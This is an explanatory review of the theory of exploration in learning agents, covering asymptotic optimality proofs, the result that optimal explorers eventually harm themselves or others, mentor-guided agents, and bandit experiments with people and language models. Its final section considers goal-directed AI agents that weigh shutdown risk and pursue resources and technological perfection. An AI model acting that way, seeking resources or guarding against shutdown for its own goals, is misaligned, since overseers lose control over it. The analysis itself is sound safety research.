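Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, therefore had to assume that the environment is recoverable in order to prove that regret grows more slowly than T. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy does almost as well from then on as one that followed the best policy all along. This is a strong assumption when γ is constant, because the agent's effective horizon never grows and the environment therefore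 has to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

### Becoming optimal in the end

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a weaker standard, comparing the discounted reward an agent can expect from now on with the most any policy could get from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over the agent's lifetime shrinks to zero, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare. The class is usually all computable environments, meaning those whose behavior, including any element of chance, a computer program could work out.

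The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal because no other policy would do better from there.

Even this standard is hard to meet. Suppose the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0, but in some environments a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. An agent that stops making such runs misses the reward in those environments, while one that keeps making them repeatedly falls short where there is nothing to unlock. Lattimore and Hutter used this dilemma to prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

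An agent that acts partly at random can avoid the dilemma. If it explores with probability 1/t in round t, for instance, the chance of exploring in any given round shrinks to zero, yet the agent never stops exploring for good. Researchers have found several agents that meet one of the two standards or something close to them:

- The Thompson-sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.
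- BayesExp checks how much it could expect to learn by exploring, and whenever the amount exceeds a slowly falling threshold, it spends a stretch of time on the actions likely to teach it most.
- Inq explores with a probability that rises with the amount it expects to learn, and it considers expeditions of every length.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced the agent Inq in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon stays bounded, as it does when γ is constant. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap shrinks to zero for the Thompson-sampling agent. They left open whether that agent is weakly optimal, though later work lists it as weakly optimal.

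### Why such an agent comes to harm

A year after Inq, Cohen and the same two colleagues proved that these guarantees have a drawback. In an environment that meets one condition, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring the event about with any fixed chance of success.

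The event they had in mind was the agent's own destruction. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal everywhere will sooner or later either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation because they think an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing much else. Their example is a hospital that may take away even patients' pens to keep them from harming themselves. The theorem doesn't establish this wider loss, however, since a chess program would also satisfy it, as would an agent in surroundings that someone else had made completely safe. The theorem applies to any event, including harm to others, so an agent that keeps getting chances to burn down the laboratory eventually will.

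Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The condition, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's expected future reward ever closer to the maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not nearly all the time. Without this condition, an agent getting almost 1 in every round could stop exploring, because nothing untried could be much better.

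The proof first shows that the agent must try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out some plan, but does so only five times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the plan has run six times, and pays 1 in every round after that.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it behaves the same in both. In the second environment, it passes up a perfect future again and again, and the gap never closes.
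4. The second environment is computable too, so an agent with the guarantee cannot behave like this. It must carry out the plan a sixth time and, by the same argument, infinitely often.

One of the plans the agent tries will be dangerous. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because destruction may remain possible on increasingly rare occasions.

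Leike and colleagues had already warned that an agent with this kind of guarantee must try every trap, in case one contains something valuable. One of the three people who proved the theorem had wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let a person fly. Not trying it risked missing something wonderful forever, and safer evidence could never completely settle the question.

The theorem does not specify when safe behavior ends, so an agent of this kind might run safely for longer than matters in practice. The result also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including those where jumping off a cliff is hugely rewarding on the sixth attempt. A designer can avoid the conclusion by ruling out such environments, but the agent's safety then depends on which ones the designer excludes.

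### Agents that can decline

An agent that maximizes discounted reward under its own prior is not guaranteed to do well in environments it considers unlikely. The standard example is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which gives every computable environment some prior probability and plans optimally on that basis. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

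Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The prior probability is 1/2 that this switch never happens and 1/4 that it has already happened at the start. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59 a round on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying, even though the action might start giving 1 in the next round.

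An agent that stops exploring may never learn which option is better, like the doctor who drops a better drug. But when some experiments are fatal, willingness to stop exploring can keep an agent alive, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable given their theorem.

How well this works depends on the prior. An agent that puts q at 0.001 when the true value is 0.1 will accept tests it should refuse, and the opposite error can keep it from testing at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic prior" that assigns a very high probability to an environment in which any departure from one particular policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. If the agent is 99% sure of this, a departure is worth at most about 0.01 a round. It will then stick to a policy that it expects to yield 0.02 a round, even if another would yield 1.

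As long as the agent follows the policy, the environment with the punishment looks exactly like the one without it, so the agent's confidence in the punishment never changes. Leike and Hutter showed that a prior of this sort exists for every computable policy, however bad. The agent abandons the policy only when it expects almost no further reward from it.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration such as Thompson sampling alleviates the problem. But if the agent explores enough to become asymptotically optimal, the theorem about destruction also applies to it. Exploring enough to correct every false belief that an action is dangerous also leads the agent to try actions that really are dangerous.

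### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, which could be a person or an existing system that people trust. The more Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's habits by watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it chooses the action that looks best under its current beliefs.

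They proved two things about Mentee, assuming a bounded horizon and priors that include both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. First, the probability that Mentee hands over control falls to zero, because the prior leaves only a finite amount to learn. Second, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would in the long run. It may do better, since it can combine what it has seen in ways the mentor never would, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

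In their experiment, agents moved around a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 in every round from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 75% of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor. It also earned more than Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson-sampling agent, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of rounds.

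The comparison is uneven because Mentee could draw on a mentor that knew the location of every trap, while its rivals had no such help. But the mentor did not need to know where the rewards were. Mentee needed its help only to avoid disasters and could work out the rest itself.

Mentee is also safe only while it explores, and only if its mentor is safe. When it isn't exploring, it can still generalize badly from what it has seen and enter a trap because it wrongly predicts a good outcome. Cohen and colleagues accept that a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions as they come up would be better, if the supervisor could always recognize them. They expect a mentor to be more useful where danger lies in long, unfamiliar sequences of actions, which a person would never carry out but might not recognize as dangerous.

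Vanessa Kosoy studied a stricter version for environments with a limited number of fully visible states. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite. The rule doesn't help in environments where states never repeat.

### When no hypothesis is complete

Mentee's guarantees hold only if the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. The agent's hypotheses may all be too simple, particularly if the world contains other agents that are equally complex. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies learners whose hypotheses only partly describe the world.

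In a robust bandit problem, a hypothesis gives a range of possible outcomes for each option, and an adversary may pick any outcome within that range in each round. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Suppose the true one puts the first drug's cure rate between 40% and 90% and the second drug's between 50% and 60%, and both rates can vary from patient to patient. A cautious doctor who knew this hypothesis would choose the second drug, because it has the better worst case, and would count on a cure rate of 50%. Regret is the shortfall from that figure, so a learner who cures 50% of patients has no regret, even if the first drug is curing 90%.

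For a class of problems in which all the relations are linear, Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that runs in a reasonable time and keeps its regret to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. A simpler version shows how it works:

1. Keep a set of average outcomes that the learner has reason to consider possible. It starts out very small.
2. If this set contains no outcome at all for some option, choose that option. Otherwise choose the option with the best worst case within the set.
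3. Use the chosen option for a whole block of rounds and average the results.
4. If the average falls outside the set, enlarge the set to include it. Then start the next block.

Longer blocks give more accurate averages, but each surprise then adds more regret. Surprises are rare because each one enlarges the set considerably. In a problem of T rounds, the best compromise is a block of about T^(2/3) rounds, or 10,000 when T is one million, and regret then also grows roughly as T^(2/3).

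Several small extensions of this class are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have an efficient learner. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a broader range of problems, including some in which the agent's actions change the state of the environment, but does not address computation time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* assesses the wider research program behind this work and concludes that the general guarantees available at the time were fairly weak.

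In a post with the same title as the joint paper, Pathak (2026) describes bandits as a stepping stone towards harder problems. Among other things, the bandit setting lacks traps, which are mistakes the learner cannot undo. The adversary can make any round disappointing, but the true hypothesis guarantees just as much in the next round, so the learner can safely start with the options it knows least about. If one of those options could be fatal, the second step of the procedure would lead the learner to it.

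## Testing whether people and language models explore as the theory says

To test whether people or language models explore in line with the theory, an experimenter needs a game whose best choices are known and a way to tell exploration from mistakes.

### What a test has to measure

The best choice depends on the horizon, so the players have to know it. Some experimenters announce a fixed number of rounds. Others end the game with a fixed probability after each round, which has the same effect as discounting by a constant γ. Experimenters also have to tell the players how they drew the options' success rates, because that determines the prior. A program can then compute the best choice after any record of results.

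The theory predicts more exploration when more rounds remain. An untried option with a flat prior has an index of 0.5 in the last round and 0.811 with 40 rounds left, so a player whose known option yields 0.7 per round should try the untried one with 40 rounds left but not in the last round.

A player who picks the option with the lower expected payoff may be exploring or may have slipped. Researchers call a preference for uncertain options directed exploration, and variation in choices that has nothing to do with uncertainty random exploration. They can separate the two with a formula such as

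chance of choosing the less-tested option = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + b)/s)).

Here d is the expected payoff of the less-tested option minus that of the other option, b is the bonus the player gives the less-tested option for being uncertain, and s is the amount of noise in the player's choices.

Suppose a player picks the option that looks 10 points worse 20% of the time when both options have equally long records. Neither option gets an information bonus in this case, so the choice noise s must be 7.2 points. If the same player picks the less-tested option 60% of the time when the expected payoffs are equal, the information bonus b is 2.9 points. Under the theory, b should be zero in the last round and higher when more rounds remain.

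### Experiments with people

It is hard to estimate b in an ordinary bandit game, because people mostly choose the option that looks better, so the option they know less about usually looks worse. Robert Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem in 2014 by dictating the first four choices of each game. Players saw either two results from each option or three from one and one from the other, and then had either one free choice or six. When they had six, they were more likely to use the first on the less-tested option, and their choices were also noisier, which is another kind of exploration.

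Earlier work had also found people responding to the value of information. Banks, Olson and Porter (1997), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Two-Armed Bandit Program*, compared a game in which the best policy never gives up immediate reward for information with one in which it always does. They estimated each person's cut-off for choosing an option, and the cut-offs in the two games differed in the direction the theory predicts. But many people's cut-offs drifted during a game, when in theory they should stay constant.

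The Gittins index itself describes individual choices poorly. In *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments*, Gans, Knox and Croson (2007) analyzed the choices of 195 students who each played three games with two decks of cards. The decks won between 15% and 65% of the time, and a win paid 10 cents. The students knew that each round had a 1% chance of being the last, so γ was 0.99. The games lasted 95, 117 and 135 rounds.

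The researchers scored several rules on how well they predicted each choice, adding a penalty for adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better, and predicting all 67,665 choices by coin toss would score about 93,800.

| Rule | Total score |
|---|---|
| Gittins index | 83,236 |
| Highest expected payoff (greedy) | 79,344 |
| Sort decks into good and bad, then pick the likelier good one | 76,776 |
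| Never switch decks | 61,659 |

Among the first three rules and a variant of the greedy rule with an adjustable prior, the index was the best description of 34 students' choices and the worst description of 101 students' choices. The last row shows a weakness in this method. People tend to stay with one deck for long stretches, so a rule that ignores every result can describe their choices better than rules that use the results.

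The experiment's design also made the index less likely to predict the students' choices. Gans and colleagues told the students that each deck had won two of three earlier draws, whatever its real rate was. Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, object that this information was inaccurate and might have made people doubt the instructions. Gans and colleagues themselves did not consider the experiment a sharp test of rationality, because they had to assume a prior that the students may not have held.

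Hudja and Woods ran a cleaner test. They told 215 American college students truthfully that every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely, and paid 50 cents per success. Each student played 30 games with either two or three options. Half the groups had a 4% chance of stopping after each round, which makes γ 0.96 and the effective horizon 25 rounds. The other groups played exactly 25 rounds. The table gives the results for two options:

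| | Theory, random end | People, random end | Theory, 25 rounds | People, 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the option with the lower expected payoff, rounds 2–10 | 5% | 26% | 5% | 25% |
| The same, rounds 11–25 | 4% | 17% | 2% | 16% |
| Switched options | 11% | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| Chose the truly better option | 82% | 73% | 80% | 70% |

People appear to explore far too much, but much of this apparent experimentation must come from staying with an option after its record has become the worse one. Random error could produce the same figures only if people who otherwise played perfectly chose at random in about a third of rounds. They would then switch in at least 16% of rounds, since half of all random choices between two options land on the other one. In games with a random end, people switched in only 12% of rounds.

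Ties in expected payoff show this more directly. If one option has one success and one failure and the other has three of each, both have an expected payoff of 0.5, but according to the theory, the less-tested option is the better choice in every round except the last. When people had not chosen that option in the previous round, they picked it less than 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from purely random choice.

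Hudja and Woods compared many possible strategies for each person. For most people, one of two rules fit best. One favors options with higher expected payoffs, and the other favors options that have paid off more. Both add a bonus for repeating the last choice. Neither rule accounts for the value of learning or the number of rounds left.

The tie result seems to contradict Wilson's finding that people seek out the less-tested option, perhaps because Wilson's players had not chosen the first four trials themselves and so had less of a habit to overcome. Inertia may also explain why older studies disagreed about the direction of the error. Gans and colleagues describe one study in which people experimented too little, probably because they disliked risk, and another in which people were short-sighted but tried inferior options too often. Someone who is slow to switch will stay too long with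 bad options and also try too few alternatives to good ones.

The data on deadlines support the theory less than Wilson's data do. Under the theory, replacing a random end with a fixed one should halve experimentation in rounds 11 to 25, from 4% to 2% with two options and from 8% to 4% with three. People's actual rates barely changed with two options (from 17% to 16%) and rose slightly with three (from 25% to 27%). Perhaps people notice the difference between having one choice left and having six, but do not keep track as the number of remaining choices gradually falls.

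These departures reduce a player's successes only slightly. Two success rates drawn at random differ by a third on average, so choosing the better option 9 percentage points less often would lose about 0.03 successes a round. The real loss is probably smaller, because people are most likely to confuse options that are nearly equal. Players therefore have little reason to learn to do better.

### Language models in simple games

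Early tests of language models found that they explored poorly. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues described bandit games to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a ready-made summary of each option's record. Other combinations of model and prompt often stopped choosing the best option after some early bad luck and never returned to it. In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that Google's small Gemma 2 models settled too early on whatever had looked best so far. The models could often describe the right procedure but then didn't follow it. Reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more.

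Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 look for gold on two planets, X and Y. In one version, both planets paid off 25% of the time. In the other, X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under each of four settings for the randomness of its output. With the least randomness, the results were:

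| | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: games with at least 80% of visits to one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Equal planets: switched after a failure | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Unequal planets: visits to the better one | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Unequal planets: switched after a failure | 2% | 1% | 10% |

When the planets were equal, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 failed about 75 times a game but switched only about twice. Switching so rarely can be a worse mistake than undervaluing information. Under a flat prior, a planet that a model dropped after a single failure still has an expected success rate of 1/3, so even the greedy rule would return to it once the other planet's success rate settled near 25%.

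The success rates in the third row are weaker evidence of learning than they seem, because all three models almost always started with X, which was the better planet. An explorer who found gold on X three times out of four would still have reason to try Y at some point, because an untried option has an index of about 0.86 with 80 rounds left. A model that never tried Y lost nothing in this game, but it would have found less gold if Y had been better than X.

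More randomness did not make Gemini-2.5 explore more usefully. At the highest setting, it left the better planet for the worse one more often, switching after 32% of successes and 51% of failures, and it visited the better planet in only 65% of rounds. It found gold 50 times on average, the same as choosing by coin toss, down from 74 at the lowest setting. The invalid answers that Wang and colleagues blame made up only about 2% of the total, so most of the loss must have another cause.

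Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. The second conclusion is hard to draw from the fit, because they capped the parameter for determinism at 5 and nearly every estimate sat at the cap. Even with the parameter at 5, the fitted model would pick an option that looks 0.25 better only 78% of the time, so it cannot reproduce how persistently the language models repeat the same choice, which it is supposed to explain.

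The bigger limitation is that the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The prompt also omitted the number of rounds, so the experiment has no theoretical optimum to compare the models' choices with.

Results that point the other way need the same scrutiny. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the better of two slot machines 89.2% of the time and easily beat Thompson sampling. They also report that it won 11,150 tokens in 12,500 rounds, which is also 89.2%, but the better machine paid out only 65% of the time. Choosing that machine in every round would win about 8,125 tokens on average, so either the game or the scoring was not as they describe it.

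### Gathering evidence and using it

A player can fail at a bandit game by trying the wrong things or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates these two mistakes. Each of its four buttons lights up red or green. One comes up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is different. In some rounds, up to three of the buttons are unavailable.

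Red is 1.8 times as likely from the odd button as from an ordinary one, and green is a fifth as likely. The chance that any given button is the odd one starts at 25%, then rises to 37.5% when pressing it gives one red light or falls to about 6% when pressing it gives one green. With these numbers, the best policy is to press the available button that is most likely to be the odd one and to name the likeliest button at the end. A player who does both identifies the odd button in 67.8% of games.

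The researchers then split each player's shortfall into two parts. The sampling loss is the gap between 67.8% and the score a perfect reasoner would have achieved with the player's own evidence. The inference loss is the gap between that score and the player's actual one.

The experiment compared 46 people, who played 100 games each, with language models in 36 configurations. People were right about 61% of the time, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well. For the eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, extended reasoning cut the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several of these models matched or beat people at inference. But models lost more than people through poor sampling in all 36 configurations, and the difference was statistically significant in 35.

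Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% chance of being the odd one, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, that average rose to 80%, and the chance that a button it pressed late in the game was the odd one rose from about 25% to 61%.

Language models that reason at length can now make sense of a raw list of results, contrary to the early finding. They are still weak at gathering evidence, and too little reasoning does not seem to be the cause. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer, yet improved less at sampling.

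GPT-5 without extended reasoning also showed a different weakness from the models in the planet game, which stuck to one option. It spread its presses too widely, when the best policy in this task is to concentrate on the leading candidate. Saying that models explore too little therefore oversimplifies both results.

### Whether models respond to the horizon

Using a model's patience to predict how much it will explore requires knowing whether it explores more when more rounds remain. In a 2023 paper, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on a version of Wilson's task. It earned more than people did but showed no sign of directed exploration. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models and did not reason before answering, so this result is weak evidence of how current models explore.

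Neither of the 2026 experiments fills the gap. The planet game always lasted 100 rounds, and the models were not told this. The button game did vary in length, and models with extended reasoning had a success rate 40 percentage points higher in games of 15 rounds than in games of 2. The difference was about 11 points for models that wrote a short chain of reasoning and 3 for models that answered at once. But pressing a button carries no penalty in that game, and the best policy is the same at every length. The models had more information in longer games, but the results don't show whether they would give up more reward to get it.

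An experimenter could easily test this directly by showing a model identical records, varying only the stated number of remaining rounds, and checking whether the bonus b rises from zero. Repeating the test with a stated chance that the task ends after each round, instead of a deadline, would also be useful, since people seem to respond to some descriptions of the horizon and not to others.

### Models that choose their own training experience

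Some AI systems now explore more literally, by choosing the experience that they or other systems train on. Developers want this because a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a problem it always solves or never solves, so a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) address this by building new training tasks from a model's own repeated attempts to improve an answer.

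In the most recent example, Induction Labs let a model choose what to try in a computer terminal, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026). The model reached up to five times more diverse states as a result. The company used this experience to train a world model, which predicts how the terminal will respond to commands, without any human-supervised data at that stage. The trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark that the developers had kept out of training.

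Odyssey's *Introducing PROWL* describes an agent that explores a virtual world by looking for situations that a world model predicts wrongly, rather than for variety. These failures become the model's next training data. The company reports that the model got better at handling moving water and objects that should stay where someone put them.

Rewarding a system for learning can also go wrong. In *Learnable Curricula via Self-Play for Verifiable Reasoning Tasks*, Wen trained one model to set problems for another and rewarded the first for how much the second could learn from them. The stream of problems collapsed unless the training also pushed strongly for diversity. With that correction and some hand-picked problems mixed in, the self-made curriculum only matched training on the original hand-picked set.

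These systems are good evidence that a model can find useful experience without a person pointing to it, but much weaker evidence about the tradeoff in the Gittins index. The developers had already set aside the computing time for exploration, and the system only chose where to look. It gave up no reward from a known option by searching, so the situation is closer to the face-cream tests, where only the final product counts. A search for novelty or prediction errors also has no built-in reason to stop, unlike the index rule.

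### From bandit games to research

A model's score on a two-option game may be a poor guide to how it would run a research program, because a researcher has to think of the options rather than choose from a list. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tests something closer to research by having agents discover the hidden rules of environments over long interactions. In February 2026, even the strongest commercial models were far below human level across its four environments. Newer models have come out since, and progress has been quick, so the gap may now be quite different.

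How much an agent should explore also depends on what it already knows. Experimenters use planets and colored buttons so that nobody has reason to expect one option to be better. A chemist choosing between two reactions knows a lot about both, and so does a model that has read the literature. With a well-informed prior, the learning premium is small, and an agent may be right to explore very little. Bandit problems also appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognize the game and apply a standard formula, but fail to notice the same tradeoff when deciding whether to abandon a half-working piece of software.

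The best policy is usually impossible to compute in realistic settings, so researchers use indirect measures. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. It measured the variety of situations a player visited, the novelty of the events the player saw, and the player's influence over the surroundings. All three correlated with faster progress in both adults and children. Variety rose quickly and then leveled off, while influence kept growing, which suggests that players look around first and then work on gaining control. Without a discount factor or a known optimum, the study can't show whether anyone explored too much or too little.

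A developer can leave the exploring to a separate program, so a language model's own tendencies may not determine what an AI system does. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that chose options themselves with ordinary bandit algorithms that received the text as a list of numbers. The ordinary algorithms generally matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost, though the language models kept an advantage on some tasks where the reward depended on the meaning of the text. A combined system, which took several estimates of each reward from a language model and added a bonus where the estimates disagreed, had a regret of 2.6 on one such task, compared with 8.2 for the better of two ordinary algorithms. The developer of such a system sets how much it explores by choosing the size of the bonus.

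## Predicting when a goal-directed AI would invest in research

If an AI agent pursued a goal and allocated its own resources, we would need to know what it could gain from learning before we could predict its research. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such an agent never expects to do worse by learning, as long as getting the information uses none of its resources.

### Why almost any goal gives some reason to learn

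Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on probabilities that take more evidence into account. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that, before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

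The proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick one act and live with it whatever the evidence would have shown. With the evidence, it can pick the best act for each result separately. It could still pick the same act every time, so it cannot do worse on average. If w(k) is the probability of result k and U(j, k) is the expected utility of act j given that result, then

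Σ w(k) × max over j of U(j, k) ≥ max over j of Σ w(k) × U(j, k).

Suppose a doctor with one patient left hears, at no cost, how someone elsewhere responded to the new drug. If that person recovered, the doctor prescribes the new drug, which now has an expected cure rate of 2/3. If not, the doctor prescribes the standard drug, which cures 60%. On average, the news raises the patient's chance of a cure from 60% to 63.3%. If the standard drug cured 70%, neither result would change the prescription, so the news would have no value.

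The proof of Good's theorem does not depend on what the utilities measure, so it applies equally to an agent that wants cures and one that wants paperclips. It does assume, among other things, that observing something does not change it, which fails when opening the oven to check a soufflé ruins it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim plainly false. Bostrom adds that the usual model leaves out agents whose knowledge is visible to others and agents that value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake.

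Within those limits, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to learn. But research usually takes time or other resources, and the index, rather than the theorem, determines how much the agent should give up to do it.

### Six questions

To predict whether an agent would run a trial, someone would need to answer six questions:

1. How much does the agent discount later rewards, including for the chance that its task ends or someone shuts it down?
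2. What does its present method yield?
3. How good could the untried method plausibly be, and how likely is that?
4. What does a trial cost, and how long does the result take?
5. Can the agent undo a mistake?
6. Would the agent recognize a good result?

When one trial settles the matter, the answers fit into a single condition. The agent should run the trial if

W × [p(v − λ) − qλ] > C.

Here W is the total discounted weight of the rounds after the result arrives, and λ is the present method's yield. p is the probability that the new method works, v is its yield per round if it does, and q is the probability that the trial ends all future yield. C is the resources the trial uses, including any output the agent loses while running it. If the evidence arrives gradually, the agent needs the full index calculation instead.

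The condition follows from the earlier formulas for one trial and for fatal tests. Its inputs are mostly conjecture, even for existing systems. Nobody has established what discount factor a language model would apply over a long task, and current models do not reliably explore as the theory prescribes. The procedure therefore predicts what an agent would do if it pursued its goal well.

### One long shot, four agents

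Suppose four agents can each try a method that has a 10% chance of being one that yields 1 in every round, including the trial. Otherwise, it always yields nothing. The trial is safe and takes one round, during which the agent cannot use its present method. Three of the agents have γ = 0.99. The fourth has three rounds left and does not discount them.

| Agent | Present yield | Expected loss in the trial round | Expected gain afterwards | Decision |
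|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, with a poor method | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.93 | Runs the trial |
| Patient, at 99% of what its goal allows | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 | Declines |
| Three rounds left, with a poor method | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | Declines |
| Patient, wants only 0.25 a round | 0.3, which is enough | 0.9 satisfactory rounds | 0 | Declines |

The agent near its ceiling is as patient as the one with the poor method, but it has almost nothing to gain. It would need an effective horizon of about 890 rounds for the trial to be worthwhile. The agent with the deadline would run the trial if it had one more round.

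If the trial did not interrupt production, each agent would give up at most the gain shown in the table to run it. The patient agent with the poor method would give up to 23 rounds of its present output. The agent near its ceiling would give up to about a tenth of one round's output, so it would still do research that required less than that.

The agents differ even more in how much risk they would accept. The patient agent with the poor method would run the trial at up to a 23% risk of destroying itself. The agent near its ceiling would refuse the trial at a risk slightly above 1 in 1,000, however patient it was.

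The value of research also depends on how reliably the agent can recognize a method that works. Suppose the trial only reports a pass or a fail, one in ten worthless methods passes, and the agent would never notice the error after adopting one. A method that passes has only a 53% chance of working. The agent with the poor method would still switch, though its expected gain falls from 6.93 to 4.26. The agent near its ceiling would not give up a yield of 0.99 for a 53% chance of 1, so the report could not change its choice and would be worthless to it even if the trial used no resources.

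The agent that wants only a "good enough" result declines the trial because a better method would add nothing. Such a goal discourages research only once the agent has met it. If the agent needed 0.5 a round, its present method would fall short in every round, and the agent would run the trial even if a failed trial were certain to destroy it.

Such an agent can also keep working because it doubts that it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking its count indefinitely if it had nothing better to do and checking used no resources. If it put the chance of a mistake at one in a million, and another check would catch and correct half of all mistakes, that check would be worth half a millionth of the value of achieving the goal, so even a tiny use of resources could outweigh the benefit.

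### Would most agents seek better technology?

Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent agent without serious rivals would pursue technological perfection is more plausible if the agent is patient. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success has an index of 0.91, so it is worth trying unless the present method already yields at least 91% of what success would yield.

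Having many possible improvements to pursue also strengthens the case for investing in research. An agent that depends on computing, energy and materials can look for savings in all of them, and most savings would be useful whatever it was trying to make. If it found 100 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 63%.

Discounting at a constant rate also gives the agent no date after which it should stop investing. Bostrom points out that, for an agent expanding into space, discounting shrinks the cost of a probe launched far in the future by the same factor as the resources it would bring back. The same is true of a research project if it has the same prospects later as it has now.

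But several results in the theory count against "perfection". Because of incomplete learning, even an optimal agent may permanently abandon a method that is better than the one it keeps. If the agent's goal has a ceiling, further improvement can become nearly worthless long before the technology is perfect. Exploration can also take very little of an agent's time, since the share of rounds spent on inferior options shrinks towards zero under the Lai-Robbins formula.

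The share shrinks because the list of options is fixed. In real research, new options keep arriving, often as a result of earlier discoveries, but they prevent this decline only if they keep offering a realistic chance of beating the best method so far. For example, suppose every new method's yield is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one trial reveals it. An agent with γ = 0.99 that already has a method yielding 0.95 should then ignore all the new methods.

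Suppose improvements compound because each one builds on the last. An attempt uses 20% of one round's output and has a 10% chance of permanently raising output by 10%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected gain is 0.99 of a round's output, almost five times what the attempt uses. After a success, both amounts grow by 10%, so the next attempt is just as worthwhile and the agent never stops investing. But if each success also multiplied the next attempt's chance of success by 0.9, the agent would stop after 16 successes, with 4.6 times its original output.

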